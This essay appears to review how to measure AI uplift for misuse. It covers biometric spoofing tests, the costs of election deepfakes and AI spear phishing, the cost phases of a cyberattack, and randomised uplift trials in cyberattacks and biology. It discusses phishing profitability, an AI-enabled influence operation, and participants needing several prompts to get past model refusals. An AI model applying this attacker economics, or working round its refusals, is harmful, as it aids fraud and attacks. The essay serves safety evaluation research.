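Reporting each route separately would also work well for AI. Suppose an evaluator measured a model's help with 14 harmful tasks and published only the average. That average could hide a large gain on one cheap scam if the model made no difference on the other 13 tasks, just as the uneven service's average hid the photo attack.

Biometric testers also show that an evaluation can start with cheap attacks and still test for the worst case, by carrying out each attack as well as its limits allow. If nothing is known about attackers' skill, ISO/IEC considers it valid for a security evaluation to assume that they always use fakes of the best possible quality. iBeta uses photos and fingerprints from volunteers because these produce better fakes than a thief could probably make. An AI evaluator could similarly choose a low-skill task and then make a serious effort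 to find out how much the model can help with it.

The comparison is weaker on what the tests measure, because a biometric laboratory rates a defence against a fixed catalogue of attacks, while an uplift study measures a change in what the attacker can do. An IAPAR of 5% means that a false object fooled the system in one attempt out of 20. It does not show whether AI made the object easier to produce, or whether a novice could have produced it.

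The closest thing to a baseline in these tests is the false accept rate, which is how often the system accepts a stranger who makes no effort to deceive it. The FIDO Alliance requires this rate to be below 1 in 10,000 at the top level for device components. A component that only just met this limit and the 7% limit for false objects would accept a false object 700 times as often as a stranger's own face. This increase is a kind of uplift, but it comes from using any false object, and most of those in the catalogue don't require AI. To measure what AI adds, a laboratory would have to compare attackers who have an AI tool with attackers who have only a photo and a printer.

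Effort ratings are more promising for this purpose. If a new tool moves an attack from Level C to Level A, it has clearly helped people with few skills. But experts assign the levels by judgement, without testing what laymen can do with the tool. The levels are also so broad that an attack would stay in Level B even if a tool cut the work from six days to two.

Another difference is that every successful impostor gets roughly the same thing, acceptance as the victim. A cheap photo and an expensive mask are substitutes, so it makes sense to worry most about the photo. iBeta's looser limit for expensive attacks is reasonable if these attacks are rarer and do no more damage. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI misuse, where the harms range from small frauds to mass-casualty weapons. Few people would accept a safeguard that failed one time in 20 against someone building a biological weapon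 just because such attackers are uncommon. AI developers mostly set the thresholds in their safety policies by severity of harm instead of attacker effort.

A good result against easy attacks is also poor evidence about hard ones. ISO/IEC warn that error rates for one set of false objects can't be assumed to apply to another, and that different laboratories may get different results even with the same species. FIDO's rules make this problem worse, because the laboratory has to tell the company well in advance which species it will use and how it will produce them. This is probably fair to companies, but it lets them prepare their products for those 14 species in particular, and real attackers give no such notice.

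Easy and hard attacks can also require different defences. Ming, Visani and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras*, reviewed more than 50 ways to detect false faces with an ordinary camera. Methods that measure depth can detect flat photos and screens but generally not 3D masks. Ming and colleagues found that photos and videos were by far the more common attacks at the time, partly because good masks were expensive. A product that relied on depth would therefore have stopped most real attacks but failed against an attacker who could afford a good mask.

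A product can also stop an expensive attack but miss a cheaper one. Some detection methods look for the tiny changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. They can detect masks, which have no pulse, but not a high-quality video of the victim, which shows those changes. A laboratory that tested such a product only with expensive masks would pass it.

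## What attacks cost with and without AI

Researchers have compared the cost of attacks with and without AI for fake political content and phishing. For computer break-ins, they have mostly estimated how the cost divides among the stages of an attack. All these figures are rough, and some are better evidence of who does the work than of what it costs.

### Election deepfakes

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that AI would flood voters with convincing fakes. Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal risk framework, and Arvind Narayanan checked this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They took all 78 examples from WIRED's database of known uses of AI in political content worldwide and sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive anyone. For each deceptive example, they estimated the cost of making something similar without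 AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or voice actor.

Of the 78 examples, 39 were not meant to deceive. In one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In one well-known case, New Hampshire voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily.

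A few hundred dollars is a trivial expense for a government or a large campaign, so AI saves them very little. But someone with no budget saves nearly all of it, because AI makes fakes almost free. A reader raised a related objection in the comments on Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (2025), arguing that money is not the only measure of ease, and that AI can also save work and time or let more people do the job. Schneier agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan. He thinks people share political content mainly to show which side they are on, and often don't care whether it is true.

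Most of the people spreading falsehoods in 2024 did not use AI. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* covers 941 false items about the US election, and only 6% of them involved AI. "Cheap fakes" are misleading pictures and videos made without AI, for example by slowing down a politician's speech to make it sound slurred. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, they were seven times as common in that collection as items involving AI. They were about ten times as common as deepfakes in one Indian fact-checker's work and over 20 times as common in Bangladesh. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that many viral items in the US were cheap fakes.

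The most common tactic in the American collection, used in 147 cases, was to make a false claim without offering any evidence, which was cheaper still. If the harm is spreading a political lie, typing out the false claim is the cheapest existing method.

Fact-checkers can count AI content only if they recognise it, so these counts may have missed the best deepfakes. The costs are Kapoor and Narayanan's own estimates, not prices anyone paid, and the two had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. They also left financial scams out of their argument, although four of the 78 examples were scams using fake videos of politicians. They accept that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, so their conclusion doesn't extend to fraud.

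The sample is also old. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) found AI-generated content in 14% of its network's fact-checks for November 2025. The share rose to 16% in December, then a record, according to *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (EDMO, 2026). It was 15% in June 2026, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026* (EDMO, 2026), which attributes that month's rise mostly to fake videos of football fans. These shares aren't directly comparable with the American 6%, because the fact-checkers and topics differ. They do suggest that AI content is no longer quite so marginal, although about 85% of the European fact-checks concerned something else.

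The change in political advertising is much larger. American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies they spent about $60,000 in 2024.

### The cost of reaching people

Kapoor and Narayanan also raise the earlier objection to Musser's propaganda study, that distribution is the hard part, and argue that AI doesn't make distribution any cheaper.

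Spending on AI-generated ads in the midterms fits this argument. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reports spending through early October that averages about $470,000 per ad. If AI saved a campaign $5,000 on making each ad (an invented figure), the saving would be about 1% of that average. However, these campaigns bought ads openly, and a covert operation would have different costs.

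In one recent case, AI probably did help with distribution. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected and stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories, and tried to place almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the stories because they seemed authentic. Better writing let the operatives reach real audiences without paying for advertising. Hiring seven human writers instead would have cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

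### Phishing emails

For phishing, researchers have run an experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around university campuses and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided these people into four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked on a link:

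- The control group received a generic email, which the researchers had adapted from real spam until email filters let it through.
- Another group received an email that human experts had written for students and researchers.
- A third group received emails from an AI system that searched the web for information about each person and then wrote to them individually.
- The last group received emails from the same system, but a human could correct them first.

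Heiding and colleagues then estimated what a phisher would earn from each approach. The last row below is based on their middle assumption about how many clicks lead to a payment, with the phisher's time valued at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

| | Generic | Human expert | AI | AI with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who clicked | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Assumed or measured labour per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes 24 seconds |
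| Other costs per email | 1 cent | 1 cent | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Estimated profit per hour | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |

The AI system cost about four cents per email to run. The researchers also did the same research and writing by hand for four people, which took an average of 34 minutes per person. That time is worth about $3 at the Russian wage and $20 at the American one, so nearly all of the saving is labour.

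The AI's uplift is 42 percentage points over the generic email and zero over the experts' email. The groups were so small that the true difference between the AI and the experts could be almost 30 points in either direction.

The click rate for generic emails also depends on which email the researchers choose. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes one with 7,225 students and eight conditions. The review gives an average click rate of 13.3% for that experiment, but 37.3% for an email threatening problems with course registration. A control email that effective would have cut the AI's uplift from 42 percentage points to about 17.

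A more serious problem with the cost comparison is that it counts half an hour of labour for every recipient, even though the experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone in their group. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, which is close to the one minute allowed for an AI email. With that correction, the experts would have made about $81 an hour, not far below the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues point out that a single email probably wouldn't work so well on a larger and more varied group. AI's cost advantage is therefore large if each target needs an individual email and small if one email suits them all.

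The estimated profits also rest on a guess about what happens after the click. Heiding and colleagues could find no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed one from legitimate marketing, 2.35%, and assumed a payment of $136. An AI email then brings in

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

After five cents of other costs and nine cents of labour, the profit is $1.58 per person targeted. The researchers valued the time they spent building their system at $16,120, so a phisher would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that. The number rises to about 54,000 at the lowest payment rate they tried (0.6%) and falls to about 2,900 at the highest (7.9%).

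These figures leave out the work of turning a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high. On the middle assumptions, only about 32 minutes of follow-up per click, paid at the Russian wage, would wipe out the AI's profit. If Herley is right that thieves are short of accomplices to move stolen money, this step could well cost more than that.

The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Models were already improving quickly. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-generated emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in a similar study a year earlier.

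The best published estimate of what AI emails save a phisher is still the one from 2024. Later studies have mostly measured how people react to AI emails, without repeating the cost comparison. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) measured real clicks on AI-written emails sent to 108 older volunteers. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found AI-written emails and real phishing emails, but didn't measure whether anyone would click. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) surveyed people on what they would do with AI emails that contained varying amounts of detail about the recipient's workplace. It cautions that cheaper writing doesn't make every message convincing.

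### Where the money goes in a cyberattack

A phishing email is often only the start of a longer attack on a company or government. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide such attacks into seven phases and examine where AI could reduce the resources needed. They think the main risk is that AI could drastically reduce the resources needed for phases that used to take so much time or skill that only well-funded groups could complete them.

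Their method resembles the way statisticians measure inflation. They start with a "basket" of typical attacks and look for bottlenecks, the phases that hold attackers back. They then propose testing how much time, skill or effort a model saves in those phases compared with ordinary tools, and combining the results into a score for how much cheaper the attacks have become.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose the basket after reviewing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. Attackers had used AI in every phase of an attack, for tasks such as researching a target, getting help with code and finding sensitive documents. They concluded from this review and their own tests that the AI of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and was not yet giving them breakthrough abilities. The records of AI use came largely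 from known hacking groups using Google's Gemini, so they may be a poor guide to what beginners do or what people do with other models.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 or later without AI. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of average skill would do the work. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

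| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Pursuing the goal once inside | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installing them | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

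If AI made the exploitation phase free, the average attack would become only about 10% cheaper. Halving the cost of preparing the tools would save more, about 18%. The arithmetic is the same in an attack tree. A test that shows a large improvement in one phase is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that phase's share of the total cost.

Costs vary widely around these averages. Pursuing the goal after breaking in costs $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without one exceptional attack, on the software company SolarWinds. The researchers also chose attacks that did, or could have done, exceptional damage, so their figures are useful for thinking about severe harm but don't show what the cheapest attack costs an ordinary criminal.

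Rodriguez and colleagues have also only partly carried out their own plan. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 security challenges and reported success rates for different skills. It solved 11 challenges overall, succeeding 40% of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection and about 6% of the time on exploiting flaws. These rates suggest where costs might fall, but they don't measure time or money saved. A model that succeeds 40% of the time might save an expert a great deal of work, or almost none if checking its failures takes as long as doing the task.

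### Why cost figures are unreliable

Most of these estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to the attacker's time. Rodriguez and colleagues used a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $240 an hour for full-time work, which is 44 times the Russian wage in the phishing study. An attack that takes 100 hours of work would cost $24,000 at the first rate and $547 at the second. Both rates are reasonable, because a specialist at Google could earn much more from other work than a low-paid phisher could. But a cost figure is of little use as a baseline without a description of the attacker.

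Researchers who want market prices instead can look at what criminals advertise, though these are only asking prices. Buyers may negotiate a lower price, or they may pay for something that doesn't work, and in an illegal market they can't easily get a refund. Finding a reliable seller also takes time and contacts, which a novice may not have. A tester who treats the advertised price as the full cost will often underestimate the cost of the existing route, and therefore the uplift from AI.

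These comparisons usually omit another large cost, the risk of punishment. The US communications regulator fined the man behind the fake Biden call $6 million. Even a 1% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of $60,000, which makes the cost of the recording almost irrelevant, since it would have been at most a few hundred dollars without AI. If AI doesn't change the risk, leaving it out doesn't affect the absolute saving, but it makes that saving look like a much larger share of the total cost.

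The risk of getting caught may differ, though. An attacker who clones a voice with AI can work alone, without having to trust a hired impersonator to keep quiet. But an AI company may keep records of what its users do, and OpenAI did catch the Iranian operation. It isn't clear which method is safer for the attacker, and we can't find out by comparing production costs.

### When cheaper attacks reach new victims

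So far, the figures mostly support caution about AI's added help, because the fakes were already cheap and the expensive steps often lay elsewhere. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that an old method can still do much more damage once it becomes cheaper. They start from a simple formula for an attack on software:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

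Attacking a program costs roughly the same however many users it has, so attackers prefer programs with millions of users. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier.

Suppose an attack earns ten cents per user. Attacking a program with 10 million users brings in $1 million, which is worthwhile even if preparation costs $200,000. Attacking a program with 10,000 users brings in only $1,000, which is not worthwhile if preparation costs $5,000. If AI reduces that cost to $500, attacking the small program becomes profitable too, and there are a great many small programs.

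A comparison with existing methods could easily miss this harm. A skilled attacker could always break into the small program, so a test of ability would show no uplift. Even a test of cost would show a saving of only $4,500. But nobody had a reason to attack the program before, so all the damage to the program's users would be new.

Carlini and colleagues expect a similar change in how attackers treat individual victims. Until now, an attacker could study one person closely or attack millions in the same way, but could rarely do both. The four-cent personalised email is an early example of tailoring attacks at scale, although the phishing study shows that personalisation isn't always necessary. Mistakes matter less than in most jobs, because an attacker who fails with 10% of victims loses only about 10% of the income.

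Carlini and colleagues, like Herley, confine their argument to crime for profit. They did not expect the models of early 2025 to help governments much, which already had the resources they needed.

Defenders can use cheap automation too. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models attackers who act only when they expect to profit, and predicts that AI will help such attackers sooner than defenders. Heiding and colleagues also expect attackers to benefit more, but some of their results are encouraging for defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, far too high for an ordinary inbox.

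AI can make an attack more profitable even when it raises the cost. Carlini and colleagues searched a public archive of half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other private information. An existing tool could process the archive for $1.50, while a language model cost between $60 and $100. But the model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as the older tool, and made fewer mistakes. The researchers calculated that the model would be worth the extra money if each password were worth more than 40 cents. They also expected the price to keep falling, since GPT-4o mini was already more accurate on their task than the original GPT-4 and cost a hundredth as much.

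## Trials that give people AI and measure what they achieve

Researchers can use cost estimates to identify where AI might help an attacker. To test whether it does, they give AI to some of the people attempting a task and withhold it from the others. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets AI, so the two groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, and a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI. An uplift trial randomises the people who stand in for attackers, whereas the phishing experiment randomised the people who received the emails.

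So far, AI has helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but has made little clear difference to whether they can finish a laboratory project or a cyberattack. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and it isn't clear that any of the control groups had access to the cheapest existing method.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't recruit real terrorists or cybercriminals, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers, whose motives and circumstances differ. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience running trials of AI, some on harmful tasks and others on harmless ones. These trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

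The group with AI can usually also use everything the control group can. Control groups' resources vary a lot. Paskov and colleagues heard of some that had only basic web search or other non-AI tools, and others that had access to human experts or alternative software. Participants know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try.

A trial can measure whether participants finish a task or how highly an expert rates their written plans. Finishing the task is closer to causing real harm, but very few novices may manage it. Plans are easier to test, but someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. In both cases the organisers have to pick a particular task, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

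The number of participants limits how small a difference a trial can detect. If the success rates in the two groups are p and q, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the 95% chance that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, 7.84 becomes 13. Detecting a rise from 40% to 58%, for example, takes about 117 people per group for an 80% chance and 194 for a 95% chance. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many people.

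Researchers disagree about which mistake to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, to avoid false alarms. With a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, that would require about 50% more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model. They recommend less strict corrections than usual for measuring many outcomes, since strict corrections can hide a real risk. That seems reasonable for deciding what to investigate further, but if AI has no effect on any of 20 measured outcomes, a trial that tests each at the usual 5% level without correction will produce one false alarm on average.

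### RAND's cyberattack trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges that involved working through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

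RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, but its summary of the trial doesn't define the cut-off between the two groups. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants had eight hours.

Most differences in how many people completed a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. RAND describes this as limited evidence that novices benefit more.

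The 18-point difference could easily be real. Suppose the trial had compared 40 novices with AI to 40 without, and AI had raised the completion rate from 40% to 58%. These figures are hypothetical except for the 18-point difference. A trial of that size would detect the improvement little more than a third of the time. The harder chains are even less informative, because when nearly everyone fails a task, the results can't show whether AI helped slightly.

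Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They also include only people who finished, so they no longer compare randomly chosen groups. If AI helped some slower people finish at all, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. This help could matter even if it doesn't improve skilled attackers, because it could bring in people who would otherwise have given up at the start. RAND recommends that AI companies try to avoid enabling these new attackers.

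The models' refusals also made participants less efficient. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards in place. Someone who knew how to get around the refusals might have gained more.

RAND says in its summary only that the control groups had no access to AI, not whether they could search the web, use ready-made attack software or get help from other people. The 18-point gain is therefore relative to having no AI, and we can't tell how much of it a novice could have got from a search engine or a cheap tool.

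### Two laboratory trials

The largest public trial in a biology laboratory comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 156 hours to attempt five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used low-risk materials and gave no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

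The control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. The organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

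| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which five of the 76 people without AI and four of the 77 with AI achieved. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells came close, and people with AI succeeded at that task about six days earlier. People with AI also tended to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

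The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the control group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

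Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up a result like this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits set in advance. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. For the three core tasks, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. Many people would worry about an improvement much smaller than fivefold in a skill that could contribute to a pandemic.

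Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to spot errors or ask the right questions. Some made little use of AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse. But participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

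The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project.

The other trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still occur by chance about one time in four.

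After this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that uplift studies should aim for detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Watching ten people can reveal how AI helps or fails. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist. But ten people are too few to measure how large the uplift is, which a company needs to know if its decision depends on a threshold. That is hard to measure without the larger samples that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

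Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit if necessary. This makes uplift easier to detect, because the tasks are chosen, or made harder, so that people usually fail without AI. Such a trial can show that AI is able to help, but it will probably overstate how much AI helps someone who has more time or can choose an easier method.

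### Written plans and computer-based tasks

Earlier trials had tested written plans for biological attacks. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND published a trial in 2024 in which 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI's trial that year gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 biologists and 50 students, and any gain over the internet alone was too small to be statistically significant.

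Results with newer models have been more striking. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use web search and other non-AI sources.

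AI raised average accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 were in a standard randomised trial and did their tasks in one condition only. Alternating has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but what they learn while using AI may help them later when they don't have it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

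AI did not help on one of the eight problem sets, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this set, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the hard part, which was finding the paper. If they are right, a single well-chosen document gave novices everything the AI would have given them. The evidence is not very strong, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. Still, few other trials of AI misuse show what might happen when the control group gets better resources.

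Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone, as well as people with and without it. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Without this comparison, readers could easily have mistaken poor use of the models for a lack of ability in the models. Novices who learned to rely on the models more could probably have gained more.

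On three of the four problem sets with expert results, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that AI makes a novice as capable as an expert with plenty of time.

The UK's AI Security Institute has found similarly large effects on written work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also states that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. That claim is hard to reconcile with Active Site's result, although Hong and colleagues point out that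 other hands-on studies have been small, short or both. Both findings could be right if AI helps with some techniques much more than others.

The effect on written plans also varied in the Amazon study. Experts who didn't know which participants had used AI rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

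The researchers measured uplift in two ways. They compared people who planned with AI from the start with people who planned without it, and they asked people who had made a plan without AI to improve it with AI on a second day. The control group didn't return for a second day, so some of that improvement could have come from the extra time.

### What the control groups had

None of these trials clearly gave the control group the cheapest existing route:

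| Trial | Information | Ready-made tools | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 157 people | No AI; web search not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Laboratory work, 153 people | Internet without AI | Equipped laboratory | Prohibited |
| Laboratory work, 10 people | Internet without AI | Equipment and materials | Free help from an expert when stuck |
| Biology problems, 57 people | Web search and other sources without AI | Not specified | Not specified |
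| Amazon's weapon plans | Traditional search engine | Not specified | Not specified |

Only the Los Alamos control group clearly had expert help, which the organisers offered to keep people moving through the experiment, not to represent what an attacker could get. In Active Site's trial, participants could read online forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging. Its control group therefore had less help available than an ordinary internet user, who can ask questions on forums for free.

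The missing alternatives matter most where AI appeared to help. Giving the control group better resources would probably have reduced the uplift that Zhang and colleagues found, as the result with the scientific paper suggests. The missing alternatives matter less for Active Site's main result, because AI added little even to the limited resources people had.

Whether paid help belongs in the baseline depends on the attacker. Someone planning a biological attack alone can't easily hire a biologist, who might ask questions or call the police. For that person, web search may well be the cheapest option actually available. There is a better case for a stronger baseline in computer crime. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code prepared by better programmers. A control group without such code would represent those attackers poorly, and comparing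 AI users with it would overstate how much AI helps.

Vaccaro and colleagues include "commodity software" among the conventional tools a model should be compared with. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested describing exactly which tool or way of working AI replaces, and agreeing on standard control conditions for common settings. Some researchers already give control groups other software or access to experts, so a stronger comparison is possible, but it would be expensive. Adding a second control group with ready-made tools would mean recruiting 50% more people, and many more if AI added only a little to those tools.

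A trial can underestimate how much AI helps if some members of the control group secretly use it. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group uses it too. The control group would then succeed 25% of the time, and the measured uplift would be 15 percentage points instead of 20. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues heard of organisers who lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that they can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

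A trial whose control group has no AI measures the effect of having AI at all, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what that model adds to the ones people already have. A trial in which participants can use models from three companies can't show this, because even if AI helped them a great deal, they might have done just as well with models from any two of the companies.

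### Novices and experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, but AI might help skilled people more. Experts can judge which of a model's answers are right, ask more precise questions and put the results to use. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI helped their participants little, while other researchers have reported impressive results from trained scientists working with AI. If so, a trial of novices could miss the most dangerous use of a model. It also couldn't show whether a model stays within the separate limits that some companies' safety policies set for help to experts.

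A hacking contest run by the security company Hack The Box provides some evidence for this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that, among 1,078 teams, experienced ones benefited considerably from AI agents while less skilled ones did worse with them. But the contest was not a randomised trial. Only 120 teams used AI agents, and the experienced ones among them may have been better to begin with.

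RAND's results suggest the opposite, since novices gained 18 points on the easiest chain and technical participants gained only 5. The technical participants may have gained less because they didn't need help with that chain. A harder task might have shown more uplift for them, but almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. The two sets of results therefore don't establish who benefits more, which probably depends on how difficult the task is.

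The usual reply is that good trials of experts are very difficult to run because there are few experts, their time is expensive, and they specialise in different things. Paskov and colleagues report that one researcher had to study law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Random assignment doesn't reliably balance small groups, so one group might include two people who know the task well. With ten experts in each group, a trial would usually fail to detect an increase in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

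These difficulties make experts harder to study, but they don't suggest that AI helps experts less. OpenAI still recruited 50 biologists in 2024, and Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students. Researchers could also have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices. This removes much of the need to match people, although the tasks have to be equally difficult.

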